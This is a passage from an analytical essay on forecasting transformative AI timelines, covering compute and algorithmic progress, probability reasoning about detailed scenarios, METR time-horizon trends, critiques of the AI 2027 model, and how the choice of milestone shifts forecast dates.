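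Kosoy objected that the size of the workforce determines how fast algorithms improve. A constant number of researchers can keep making discoveries, so slow growth in their number doesn't show that they contributed little. Shulman agreed that when compute and labour grow together, the trends alone cannot separate their effects. Experiments that combine old software with new hardware, or the reverse, are more informative.

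Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who had helped Cotra with her report, described such a comparison for chess. With modern software, someone could have won the 1995 computer championship using about a fiftieth of the winner's compute. With modern hardware, they could have won while spending less than a thousandth as much on compute, so hardware seems to matter more. But if the goal is to play at the level of 2015, software seems to matter more, because the old programs could not reach that level with any practical amount of compute. The share of progress that came from each depends on which question one asks.

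The same difficulty affects estimates for today's AI. If compute grows 3.6-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency 3-fold, compute accounts for about 54% of their combined growth, measured in orders of magnitude, and algorithms for 46%. But Astral Codex Ten reports that the measured pace of algorithmic progress varies about tenfold between easy and hard tasks. These shares also don't show what would happen if one input stopped growing.

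Spreading probability evenly over twenty orders of magnitude gave a 51% chance of TAI within ten years at these growth rates. That chance falls to 28% if algorithms stop improving but compute keeps growing, and to 24% if compute stops growing but algorithms keep improving. The 24% figure is too high if researchers need more and more compute to find better algorithms, as Shulman's point about experiments suggests.

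The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that most of what people call algorithmic progress is progress in data. A model can learn more from a mathematician's full working for a proof than from an old argument on an internet forum, and AI companies now spend billions of dollars on material that people produce for training. If Millidge is right, part of the threefold yearly gain depends on human experts' time, and the gain may slow after companies have replaced most of their poor data, which they can do only once.

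Extra compute may also improve models less than it used to. Toby Ord estimates that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts, uses compute about a million times less efficiently than the initial training on large amounts of text. Letting a model reason for longer also improves its answers, but the developer pays for that compute every time someone uses the model. If progress depends increasingly on these methods, compute could remain the bottleneck while each order of magnitude brings less improvement than the last. Forecasters who give every order of magnitude the same probability would then overstate the chance of TAI in the next few years.

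Real-world feedback is the hardest limit to overcome with more compute. Karnofsky suggests that the main difficulty may be arranging for an AI to make a huge number of attempts at an important task. If each attempt takes a year, a million attempts take a million years, so developers would have to run them in parallel or simulate them. This is fairly easy for computer programs, which developers can test automatically, but much harder for a new drug or factory, because a simulation may leave out whatever would make the real one fail.

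The problem is smaller if long tasks break down into short ones. Astral Codex Ten argues that AGI probably doesn't need horizons of years, because most human projects consist of shorter tasks, and a series of employees who each stay less than a year can still do valuable work. This is plausible for much of the work inside an AI company, though less so for experimental science, where people can divide the work but still have to wait for results.

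## Is a fast scenario that nobody has refuted evidence of a short timeline?

Nobody can show in advance that a shortage of ideas, data or feedback will delay AI for decades. Some people therefore take seriously scenarios in which nothing delays it. Critics object that this goes from "we cannot rule it out" to "it has a real chance" without evidence. They add that a detailed story makes this mistake easier to make, because detail makes a scenario feel likely.

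The essay *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* describes one version as the "no blockers" intuition: AI used to lack something essential, researchers have now supplied it, so AGI could come at any time. Kokotajlo partly defended this intuition by pointing out that things that grow usually succeed unless something stops them. Animal breeders, for example, get results without understanding what happens inside the animals. The essay replies that breeders choose among animals that evolution has already made to work very well, and AI developers have no such stock. Another defence is that with so many people trying to build AGI, somebody will find whatever is missing. That may be true, but it doesn't show that anyone has found it yet or how long the search will take.

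### Why detail makes a story feel likely

*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) reports a 1982 experiment with professional forecasters. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. The typical estimate was 0.14% in the first group and 0.47% in the second.

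The second event cannot be more likely than the first, because every future that contains both an invasion and a suspension contains a suspension. P(A and B) is never higher than P(A), and judging it to be higher is called the conjunction fallacy. *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that the first group cannot have taken "suspension" to mean "suspension without an invasion", because each group saw only one question. The invasion made the story more convincing by giving the two countries a reason to break off relations.

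Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994) reports a related effect. Some participants put the chance that an American death was due to natural causes at 58%. Others estimated heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their average answers added up to 73%. Spelling out a possibility usually raises its judged probability, and spelling out the alternatives lowers it. Someone who reads a month-by-month account of superintelligence in 2027, with only "or it takes longer" as the alternative, will therefore tend to find the fast scenario more likely than before. An equally detailed account of thirty years of slow progress would lower their estimate.

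The higher estimate is sometimes the better one. More than 90% of Americans die of natural causes, so 73% was closer to the truth than 58%. The forecasters who read about Poland may also have learned of a crisis that the others had not imagined. Kokotajlo defends writing scenarios on these grounds in Collier's (2026) interview, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. Working through a future in detail can show that each step of a story you had dismissed makes sense, or that a story you believed has a flaw. He also grants that a complete story is much less likely to be true than a few specific claims. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance given the steps before it, the whole story has about an 11% chance.

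However, that 11% is the probability of one story, and other stories can end with TAI in the same year. If the story includes a trade war that never happens, TAI may still arrive that year. A critic who multiplies the probabilities of the steps to estimate the chance of TAI by a certain date should include only steps that every route to TAI requires.

Proponents of short timelines should already know about this problem. Yudkowsky warned futurists about it long before *AI 2027*. In *Burdensome Details*, he considers a story about an arms race with China and asks how its author knows that the rival will be China.

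### When does survival count as evidence?

Bayes' rule gives the conditions under which a scenario's survival is evidence for it:

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if the scenario is true) / P(evidence if it is false).

Suppose that in 2025 nobody could have refuted a scenario about 2029, whether or not it was going to come true. The lack of a refutation was then certain either way, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds that the scenario is true stay the same. Going unrefuted raises those odds only if people would have been more likely to refute a false scenario than a true one.

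As time passes without TAI, an early date becomes less probable. Suppose that at the start of 2025 a forecaster gives TAI a 30% chance of arriving between 2025 and 2029, spread evenly at 6% a year, and a 70% chance of arriving later or never. If TAI hasn't arrived by the end of 2026, 12 of the 30 percentage points have been ruled out. That leaves 18 out of a remaining 88, so the probability of arrival by the end of 2029 falls to 18/88, or about 20%.

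The probability of TAI in each remaining year rises slightly, from 6% to 6.8%. But the probability of every later date rises in the same proportion, so the increase doesn't favor a forecaster who expected TAI in 2027 over one who expected it in 2060.

The early dates can regain probability only through a prediction that could have failed. Suppose the forecaster thinks that some advance has an 80% chance of happening by the end of 2026 if TAI is coming by 2029, and 40% otherwise. The odds of TAI by 2029 then double if the advance happens in that time, and fall to a third of their previous value if it doesn't.

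| What the forecaster knows | Probability of TAI by 2029 |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet (start of 2025) | 30% |
| No TAI by the end of 2026 | 20% |
| No TAI, and a prediction came true that was equally likely either way | 20% |
| No TAI, and the risky prediction came true | 34% |
| No TAI, and the risky prediction failed | 8% |

### Do proponents treat non-refutation as evidence?

In online discussions, some people have argued that there must be a significant chance of very short timelines because we know roughly where AI is and how fast it is moving, but nobody has a good estimate of how far it has to go. This is a good argument for planning for several timelines, but the unknown distance could be long as well as short.

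More careful writers argue for a lower probability. Chappell, in an argument also published as *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, starts from the claim that no barrier in principle prevents superintelligence, and asks readers to accept only a 1% chance of it within five years. The lack of a refutation is a legitimate reason to keep the probability away from zero, but it doesn't show how far above 1% the probability should be.

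In the essay published by Forethought, Ord writes that being unable to disprove a timeline doesn't give anyone permission to choose it. He compares a minister who does so to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. His example is about people who choose the comfortable timeline, but the point applies equally to people who choose the alarming one. He describes *AI 2027* as an important illustration that many news outlets wrongly reported as a sharp prediction.

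### Scenarios that could have failed

In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 looks like*, an imagined history of the next five years. He wrote an account of 2022, then wrote 2023 assuming that account was true, and so on. He expected reality to diverge quickly from the story. He added that anyone who wanted to hold the divergence against him should produce a story they had written in 2021 that was as detailed and more accurate.

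*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) grades 35 of Kokotajlo's predictions for 2022 to 2024. It rates 19 as right, 9 as partly right or unclear, and 7 as wrong, including 5 of the 16 for 2024. The grading took about an hour and relied mostly on intuition, so the exact counts matter less than the kinds of predictions that were right or wrong. Kokotajlo correctly expected AI companies to earn enough by 2023 to cover the cost of training their models. He also gave a good estimate of the largest training run of 2024, but wrongly expected new factories to ease the chip shortage that year.

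Kokotajlo went over later parts of the story with Collier. He had correctly predicted that by 2025 developers would care less about making models bigger and more about letting them work for longer before answering. He had also predicted, wrongly, that AI propaganda and censorship would split the internet into separate political territories. Some of his predictions were too slow. He expected hundreds of millions of people to talk regularly to chatbots by 2026, and says that billions already do.

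Many of these predictions were risky, so their success is evidence that Kokotajlo understood where AI was going. It is weaker evidence about the date of AGI, because the published story stops in 2026, before AGI arrives, and someone who expected AGI in 2050 could have accepted most of it. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* presents the 2021 story as a reason to take its sequel seriously, but people remember the story partly because it did well. Kokotajlo's challenge to produce a better one is a fair answer to critics who wrote nothing down, though it doesn't remove this selection effect.

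In 2021, Kokotajlo foresaw the steps from models that predict text to chatbots, then to models that reason in writing, and then to agents. When Collier asked how much this record should raise confidence in *AI 2027*, he said "certainly not zero, but not infinite either". *AI 2027* covers fewer years than the 2021 forecast but needs more steps, including new architectures and an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development. His success with the earlier steps doesn't show whether he is right about the intelligence explosion.

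The AI Futures Project has also graded its own forecasts from *AI 2027*, in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). Progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the expected pace on the numerical predictions, while most of the other predictions were on schedule. OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The project had expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, to rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of the year, but it reached only 74.5%. The speed-up that AI gives to AI research was also behind schedule. The project says this grade is arguably too harsh, because it mainly overestimated the speed-up in early 2025, and AI did help more as the year went on.

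Some of the scenario's correct predictions are not evidence of a short timeline. For example, *AI 2027* describes a company that trains its models to follow a written specification. The AI Futures Project admits that this was already true when the scenario came out, so people who expected slow progress would have predicted it too.

In the scenario, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in compute and staff, the forecasters put it between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Their own timelines also grew longer over 2025. The grading therefore counts against superintelligence in 2027, but it still favours 2030 over 2060 if people who expected 2060 thought AI would improve in 2025 at much less than 65% of the *AI 2027* pace.

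*Situational Awareness: a two year scorecard* (2026) does a similar check of *Situational Awareness*, which forecast AGI by 2027. It rates three of the major predictions as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. The wrong prediction, that open-source models would fade, matters more for competition between countries than for the date of AGI. Not every prediction bears on the timeline, so adding up hits and misses can mislead.

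### From 60% to 30%

The hardest test of the charge is a forecast well above "cannot rule it out". In *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), the researcher Abram Demski defended a probability of 50% to 60% that AI far beyond human ability would arrive by about 2030. His opponent, Tsvi, who also wrote the essay on "no blockers", put the probability at about 1%. Tsvi would have disagreed with 15% too, but wouldn't have found it so strange.

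Tsvi argued that the case for short timelines lacks a premise. People see AI systems doing more and more tasks and conclude that these systems will soon do truly creative work, such as inventing new scientific concepts. This follows only if AI's creativity is improving along with its other abilities, or if uncreative AI can speed up human researchers enough for them to supply what is missing. Tsvi asked what justified either assumption.

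Demski first said that it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped right around human level. Tsvi answered that it would be no coincidence, because the models learn from what people have written. Demski agreed that this defeated the argument as stated, then cited the record of AI companies, which had twice in a few years moved past the limits of one training method by adding another. They first added training on human feedback, then training on problems whose answers a computer can check.

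Another participant, Mateusz, compared this to a game of whack-a-mole. Demski could suggest a fix for each weakness that Tsvi named, but should expect other, unnamed weaknesses. Demski replied that developers can keep trying until they succeed, and only need AI good enough to speed up research. Mateusz answered that this might work with unlimited time, but the claim was 60% by 2030. This is the strongest point against Demski's original figure. A plausible fix for every known problem shows that success is possible, but predicting a date also requires estimating how many problems remain and how long each will take.

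Demski then worked through the next few years. A major new training method had appeared about once every two years, so only one or two more would arrive before AI assistants had to start speeding up research considerably. If they didn't, scaling alone would have to be enough before the money ran out around 2028, and Demski gave scaling alone no more than a 10% chance of succeeding by 2030. Demski was no longer sure when asked whether the whole path was plausible, and lowered the estimate to about 30%. Support theory suggests that spelling out the path should have made it seem more likely, but in this case doing so also showed how much had to go right in a short time.

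Tsvi still couldn't see what justified 30%. The remaining disagreement was about evidence, mainly whether models were already slightly creative and whether the companies were working on the right ideas.

Sceptics in the debate also made predictions that could turn out wrong. Tsvi predicted that for the next few years language models probably would not do insightful science on their own, or invent many mathematical concepts that mathematicians find as interesting as human-invented ones. Cole Wyeth, a commenter who also doubted short timelines, promised to reconsider if AI could complete realistic software tasks that take a person 8 to 16 hours. The best systems now often finish tasks of about that length, so the result of Wyeth's test is evidence for shorter timelines. Tsvi's predictions are harder to score, because somebody has to judge what counts as insightful or interesting.

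### Who has to prove what?

Tsvi also argued that long timelines are the default, because general intelligence probably needs several ideas about algorithms that a computer does not contain by chance. There is no strong evidence that researchers have most of these ideas, so we should take a fairly uninformed view, which implies "smeared out, aka 'long', timelines".

Demski objected that the same reasoning would show that bridges are a long way off, although they become far more likely once people are trying to build them. Tsvi accepted this, but replied that predicting a bridge within a few years still requires knowing something about what is needed to build the first one.

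Tsvi is right about that, but his default has the same weakness as the argument he attacks. A spread-out forecast isn't necessarily a long one, since a log-uniform prior on the wait can put a third of the probability on the next ten years. Tsvi's 1% by 2030 comes from his view that important ideas are missing and hard to find, and his reasons for that view need defending as much as Demski's do.

Collier invoked the familiar rule that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Kokotajlo accepted that a claim with a low prior needs more evidence, but thought that people often call a claim extraordinary merely because they disagree with it. He said that economists who applied the rule two hundred years ago would have rejected predictions of the growth that followed. Collier replied that people at almost any moment in history would have been right to predict that they would not live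 through an industrial revolution. Both are correct, because the rule gives the right answer in most periods but fails badly in the few that matter most.

Assigning the burden of proof in this dispute amounts to choosing a prior, so people can agree about the evidence and still disagree about whether it is enough. Suppose three people see evidence that is ten times as likely if TAI is coming within ten years as it is otherwise. Someone who started at 1% should move to 9%, someone who started at 10% to 53%, and someone who started at 30% to 81%.

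## Do forecasts from the length of tasks that AI can do escape these assumptions?

Since 2025, many forecasters have started from a measured trend in what AI can do rather than comparisons with the brain. The best-known trend comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR tracks the time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Forecasters who extend this trend don't have to estimate the brain's computation or how many ideas are still missing, so the method seems to avoid the choices that earlier forecasts depended on.

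### How METR measures a horizon

METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt a set of tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. Each task has clear instructions and a program that scores the result. AI systems then attempt the same tasks several times each, and METR fits a curve to each system's results:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* log₂ *t*.

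Here *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, *α* is higher for more capable systems, and *β* describes how quickly *p* falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the value of *t* at which *p* is one half, and it is longer than the 80% horizon. Its logarithm is *α*/*β*.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take a person, and the AI usually finishes them much faster. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of that length, so the AI's odds on a particular task can be much higher or lower. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. It always solved about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, never solved another third and sometimes solved the rest.

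METR first reported in March 2025 that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that, on a larger set of tasks, the doubling time was 196 days for 2019 to 2025 but 131 days since 2023, with a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the new figures as a horizon of about a working week for models such as GPT-6 Astra and a doubling time of 3.6 months.

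### What the horizon leaves out

Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the set that METR (2026) introduced in January would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimated task length of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and the November update added longer tasks.

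This uncertainty affects the horizon more than the trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data and found that errors in the human times could change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. If the horizon doubles every four months, an error of that size in the horizon moves a forecast by less than five months.

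The same proportional increase in time horizon may also represent more progress at some lengths than at others. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how hard each task is for AI and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute that past growth was exponential, but they see no reason why difficulty should keep rising in the same way for tasks longer than METR has tested.

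The choice of tasks matters more. METR (2026) acknowledged in a note on the measure's limits that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen than for software tasks. Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated on three measures, but mostly in programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and train on them. The November update included some tasks that call for judgement. In one, AI systems designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

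Horizons measured on real work inside AI companies are also much shorter. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared figures from OpenAI and Google with METR-style horizons that he estimated for the same models. At 80% success, the METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so at four months per doubling, the gap alone would delay a forecast by only about 20 months. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the METR trend implies, which is a more serious problem for the forecast. Five months is a short record, but if the difference in growth lasts, the date from the METR trend is much too early.

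### How the AI 2027 model turned a trend into a date

The timelines model behind *AI 2027* forecasts a "superhuman coder", an AI that does an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person. Its main forecasters, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, each supplied their own inputs. The simpler of their two methods works like this:

1. Start in early 2025 with an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of about 4.5 months.
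2. Choose the horizon that a superhuman coder needs. Jurkovic chose 1.5 months and Lifland chose 10 years.
3. Choose a curve. Each forecaster gave roughly 40% to an exponential curve, on which the doubling time stays the same, and roughly 40% to a "superexponential" one, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last.
4. Add a few months for the AI to become cheap enough, then shorten the wait because AI speeds up AI research.

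The last step simulates progress one day at a time. With the median inputs, AI already makes research 1.1 times as fast at the start, so the first day produces 1.1 days of progress. That progress makes the next day slightly more productive, and so on. Every run includes this feedback, so even the "exponential" curve grows faster than exponentially. A computer repeats the calculation many times with different inputs, and the spread of results is the forecast.

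### Infinitely many doublings in 45 months

On the superexponential curve, the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05 and the third about 3.6. If the first takes *T* months, the first *n* doublings take

*T* × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^(*n* − 1)) = 10*T* × (1 − 0.9^*n*).

As *n* grows, 0.9^*n* shrinks towards zero and the total approaches 10*T*. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into 45 months, ten times the first doubling time, and the horizon becomes infinite around the end of 2028.

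In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the model, focused mainly on this curve. The date when the horizon becomes infinite depends only on the length of the first doubling and the 10% by which each later doubling is shorter than the last. Even if the horizon started at a nanosecond and had to reach a trillion years, the curve would get there before the end of 2029.

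The table shows how little the two horizons matter. It counts a working year as 2,000 hours and leaves out step 4.

| Starting horizon | Horizon needed | Wait if every doubling takes 4.5 months | Wait if each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.5 months | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 minutes | 10 years | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 1.5 months | 17 years | 45 months |
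| 15 nanoseconds | 10 years | 20 years | 45 months |

Lifland's requirement is 80 times Jurkovic's, which adds more than two years on the exponential curve but only about eight months on the other curve. Making the starting horizon 60 billion times shorter adds about 13 years on the exponential curve and at most 16 months on the other.

A Reddit user ran the full simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds. The most likely date was still the middle of 2026, but the median moved to 2035 because many runs used slower curves. So titotal's claim is correct about the curve and the peak of the forecast, but not about the median.

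### The rest of titotal's critique

A formula that eventually breaks down can still be a good approximation for a few years, as titotal accepts. But titotal objects that the forecasters gave this one so much weight with so little reason. For example, they argued that companies now release models sooner after training them. But this would make progress look faster than it is, so it counts against the formula.

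They also argued that going from one-month projects to two-month projects takes few new skills and is easier than going from one day to two. titotal doubts this, because an amateur with tutorials can often do a week-long job, while a year-long job takes someone with years of experience, and AI has fewer examples of long projects to learn from. The recent shortening of the doubling time could mean continuing acceleration, a one-time switch to a faster exponential, or a temporary burst. None of these arguments specifically supports a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last.

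Running the model's research speed-up backwards in time reveals another problem. The model implies that AI progress was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, but Jurkovic himself estimated that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by only 3% to 30%. The forecasters had set the present speed-up to 1.1 without noticing that their equation put the speed-up in 2022 at about 0.6, which would mean that AI was slowing research down at the time.

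The forecasters preferred their second method, which first predicts when AI will match the best people on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. Their write-up fits a curve to past scores, but the simulation uses dates the forecasters chose. titotal at first called this a falsehood, then withdrew the word because a table in the write-up listed those dates. The method also extends time horizons and adds guesses for several further obstacles, so it has more inputs that nobody can check.

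titotal also drew six curves that one could defend with some story about which data to trust. Their dates for a superhuman coder are below.

| Curve | If 1.5 months is enough | If 10 years is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| *AI 2027*'s superexponential curve, with the research speed-up | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| Constant doubling time, at the pace of 2024–25 | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
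| Gradual acceleration | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| Constant doubling time, at the pace of 2019–25 | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth that levels off at ten hours | Never | Never |

The first two curves predicted that AI would have met a 1.5-month requirement by now, which it hasn't, and METR's trend shows no sign of levelling off. The three middle curves are harder to tell apart. For data up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola, another curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. But *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* found that four shapes fit a later version of the data equally well. The horizon reaches 125 years between mid-2031 and late 2033 if the doubling time stays constant, and between mid-2028 and early 2032 if it keeps shrinking.

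### What the forecasters conceded

Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo. They paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes, dropped the argument about release dates, and agreed that a graph they had shared widely did not represent the model well. Lifland had also been working on a new version that allowed for uncertainty about the 10%. Its medians were 2029 and 2030, about two years later than before, but it still gave a 25% to 40% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027.

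They kept the superexponential curve, but in most runs of the new version the doubling time stays constant at first and starts to shrink at some longer horizon. Lifland's reason is that going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks is probably much easier than going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks. Later acceleration is more plausible than acceleration from the start, but nobody has data on tasks that long. Lifland added that someone who rules out this kind of acceleration but accepts the rest of the model should still give the end of 2027 a probability of more than 10%.

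More broadly, titotal and Lifland disagreed about whether to model things that nobody has measured. titotal wanted strong theory or a good match with past data before anyone bases decisions on a forecast. Lifland thought a forecaster should include every important factor, guessing where necessary, and called the model the "least bad" one available. People have to plan with some forecast, so this is a reasonable defence of publishing the model, but it doesn't make the dates reliable. Lifland agreed that the number of freely chosen inputs was a reason to distrust them.

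### The current model

The AI Futures Project later replaced this model with one that forecasts effective compute and estimates how much of it an Automated Coder needs. The new model at first based that estimate on time horizons alone. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. He did so partly because new data suggested a doubling time of four months instead of 5.5. But he also cut the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder needs from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a constant four months per doubling, that decision alone brings the date forward by about six months.

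By August the forecasters were describing "huge weaknesses" in the method. They did not know which horizon would be enough, or whether any finite one would be, and people strongly disagreed about the curve. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* therefore added estimates based on revenue and on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. The simplest uplift model assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20. Uplift minus one must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the model predicts an Automated Coder in May 2028.

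This moves the uncertainty from the end point to the starting point. A METR study had measured an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low, while Anthropic's employees estimated 4. With the other inputs unchanged, starting from 1.2 gives May 2029 and starting from 4 gives September 2027. The forecasters found it encouraging that horizons, uplift and revenue all led to similar dates. But this is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be, because all three feed into the same model of effective compute and the same people chose the inputs.

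Their overall forecasts for the Automated Coder in August were:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

In November METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* by shortening their forecasts again. They all now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. A company with such an AI would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before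 2028.

METR's estimate is uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by any acceleration between 1.3-fold and 3-fold, and EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR had no decisive evidence that AI caused the acceleration.

### Which curve, and which horizon is enough?

Forecasting from task length changes the main choice but doesn't remove it. Cotra had to judge how much compute would be enough for TAI, while forecasters who use horizons have to judge which horizon is enough and what curve progress will follow to reach it. The AI Futures Project then converts the answer back into effective compute. These choices are fairly easy to find because the forecasters publish their inputs and let readers change them. The original 10% was the most problematic choice because it had a large effect on the date and the forecasters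 gave no reason for that value.

How much these choices matter depends on the conclusion. Suppose the 50% horizon is now 40 hours and a superhuman coder needs a horizon of ten working years, or 20,000 hours. Getting there takes nine doublings, or 2.7 years at the latest pace and a little over five at METR's original pace of one doubling every seven months. Even a horizon of 1,000 working years would take 4.7 years at the latest pace and about nine at the original one. Someone arguing that a superhuman coder could well arrive within ten years therefore doesn't need to assume a superexponential curve or a low horizon requirement. A forecast of 2027 does need a fast curve, a low requirement or separate evidence such as METR's report on Anthropic.

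Both conclusions still assume that the trend will continue and that some finite horizon on tidy, automatically scored tasks is enough. The first assumption is doubtful after about 2030 if growth in compute slows, and the second is already doubtful given how AI does on judgement and real work. But the method's errors show up within months, which is an advantage over brain comparisons. In January 2026 Cotra expected a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. By November the horizon was about a working week, though METR had changed the tasks in the meantime.

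### What the width of the forecast means

The width of the models' distributions comes from the ranges that forecasters give for each input and the weights they give to each curve, so it is not a neutral expression of not knowing. In the original *AI 2027* model, the 80% interval for the first doubling time ran from 2.5 to 9 months. Nine runs in ten therefore had a first doubling time of nine months or less, and on the superexponential curve these runs reach an infinite horizon within 90 months. Because that curve had 40% of the weight, at least 36% of the total probability had to fall within about seven and a half years (plus a few months for cutting costs), whatever the starting and required horizons. That 36% comes from the weight on the curve, so a forecaster cannot justify it by uncertainty about the horizons.

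A wide distribution can also miss things that happen. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November, the speedup that the forecasters infer from METR's report. If METR is right, the forecast was too slow, despite inputs that critics thought would make it too fast. The model's intervals cover uncertainty about its inputs but assume that its equations are right, so forecasters have to use judgement to allow for errors in the equations. The intervals also leave out political decisions, because the August dates assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible, and the November dates assume that nobody substantially slows development on purpose.

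## Does the choice of milestone bring the forecast date closer?

The AI Futures Project's dates are for AI that takes over programming or AI research. Other forecasters give dates for AI that can do every office job, every job of any kind, or enough science to double the pace of discovery. A forecaster can bring the date closer just by choosing an easier milestone. Critics object when someone then uses that date to answer a question about a harder one.

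### The milestones in use

*When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, a question Anthony (2020) posed on the forecasting site Metaculus, sets one of the lowest bars. Among other things, a single system must pass a text-only Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person. It must also score in the top quarter on SAT mathematics (part of a US college entrance exam) and learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge from less than 100 hours of play. A harder Metaculus question about the first "general" system requires a much tougher Turing test and enough skill with robots to assemble a model Ferrari, according to a summary on the Longterm Wiki.

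In mid-2026, Metaculus forecasters expected the weak system in September 2027 and the general one in November 2030. They also expected superintelligence about 28 months after the weak system. That would be January 2030, ten months before the general system, which has to be able to build the model car. Medians can't strictly be added this way, and far fewer people answered the question about superintelligence. Still, the order is a reason not to rank milestones by their names.

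In the *AI Futures Model* (2025), the AI Futures Project replaced the superhuman coder milestone from *AI 2027* with the Automated Coder. The forecast date for full coding automation also moved three to five years later, but the forecasters attributed much of that shift to other changes in the model.

The Forecasting Research Institute gave its panel a longer definition of AGI. It requires a system on sale to the public that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. The system may cost at most five times as much as the human labour.

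The table adds two milestones from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, which the next part describes, and Toby Ord's definition of TAI.

| Milestone | What it requires | Median forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | Text-only Turing test, SAT mathematics, one old video game and more | September 2027 (Metaculus, mid-2026) |
| Automated Coder | A leading AI company "would rather lay off all of their human software engineers" than stop using AI for coding | November 2027 (Kokotajlo) and January 2030 (Lifland), both from August 2026 |
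| Remote work | AI is "able to replace 99% of current fully remote jobs" | 2045 (Erdil, early 2025, for full automation of remote work) |
| Non-physical occupations | AI beats strong professionals at 90% of tasks in each | 2050 (experts) and 2047 (superforecasters), if it happens this century (spring 2026) |
| Every task | "Unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers" | 2047 (AI researchers, 2023) |
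| Every occupation | "All occupations are fully automatable" | 2116 (AI researchers, 2023) |
| Doubled progress | AI could take over the world if misaligned, and doubles the rate of scientific progress | 2038 (Ord, 2026) |

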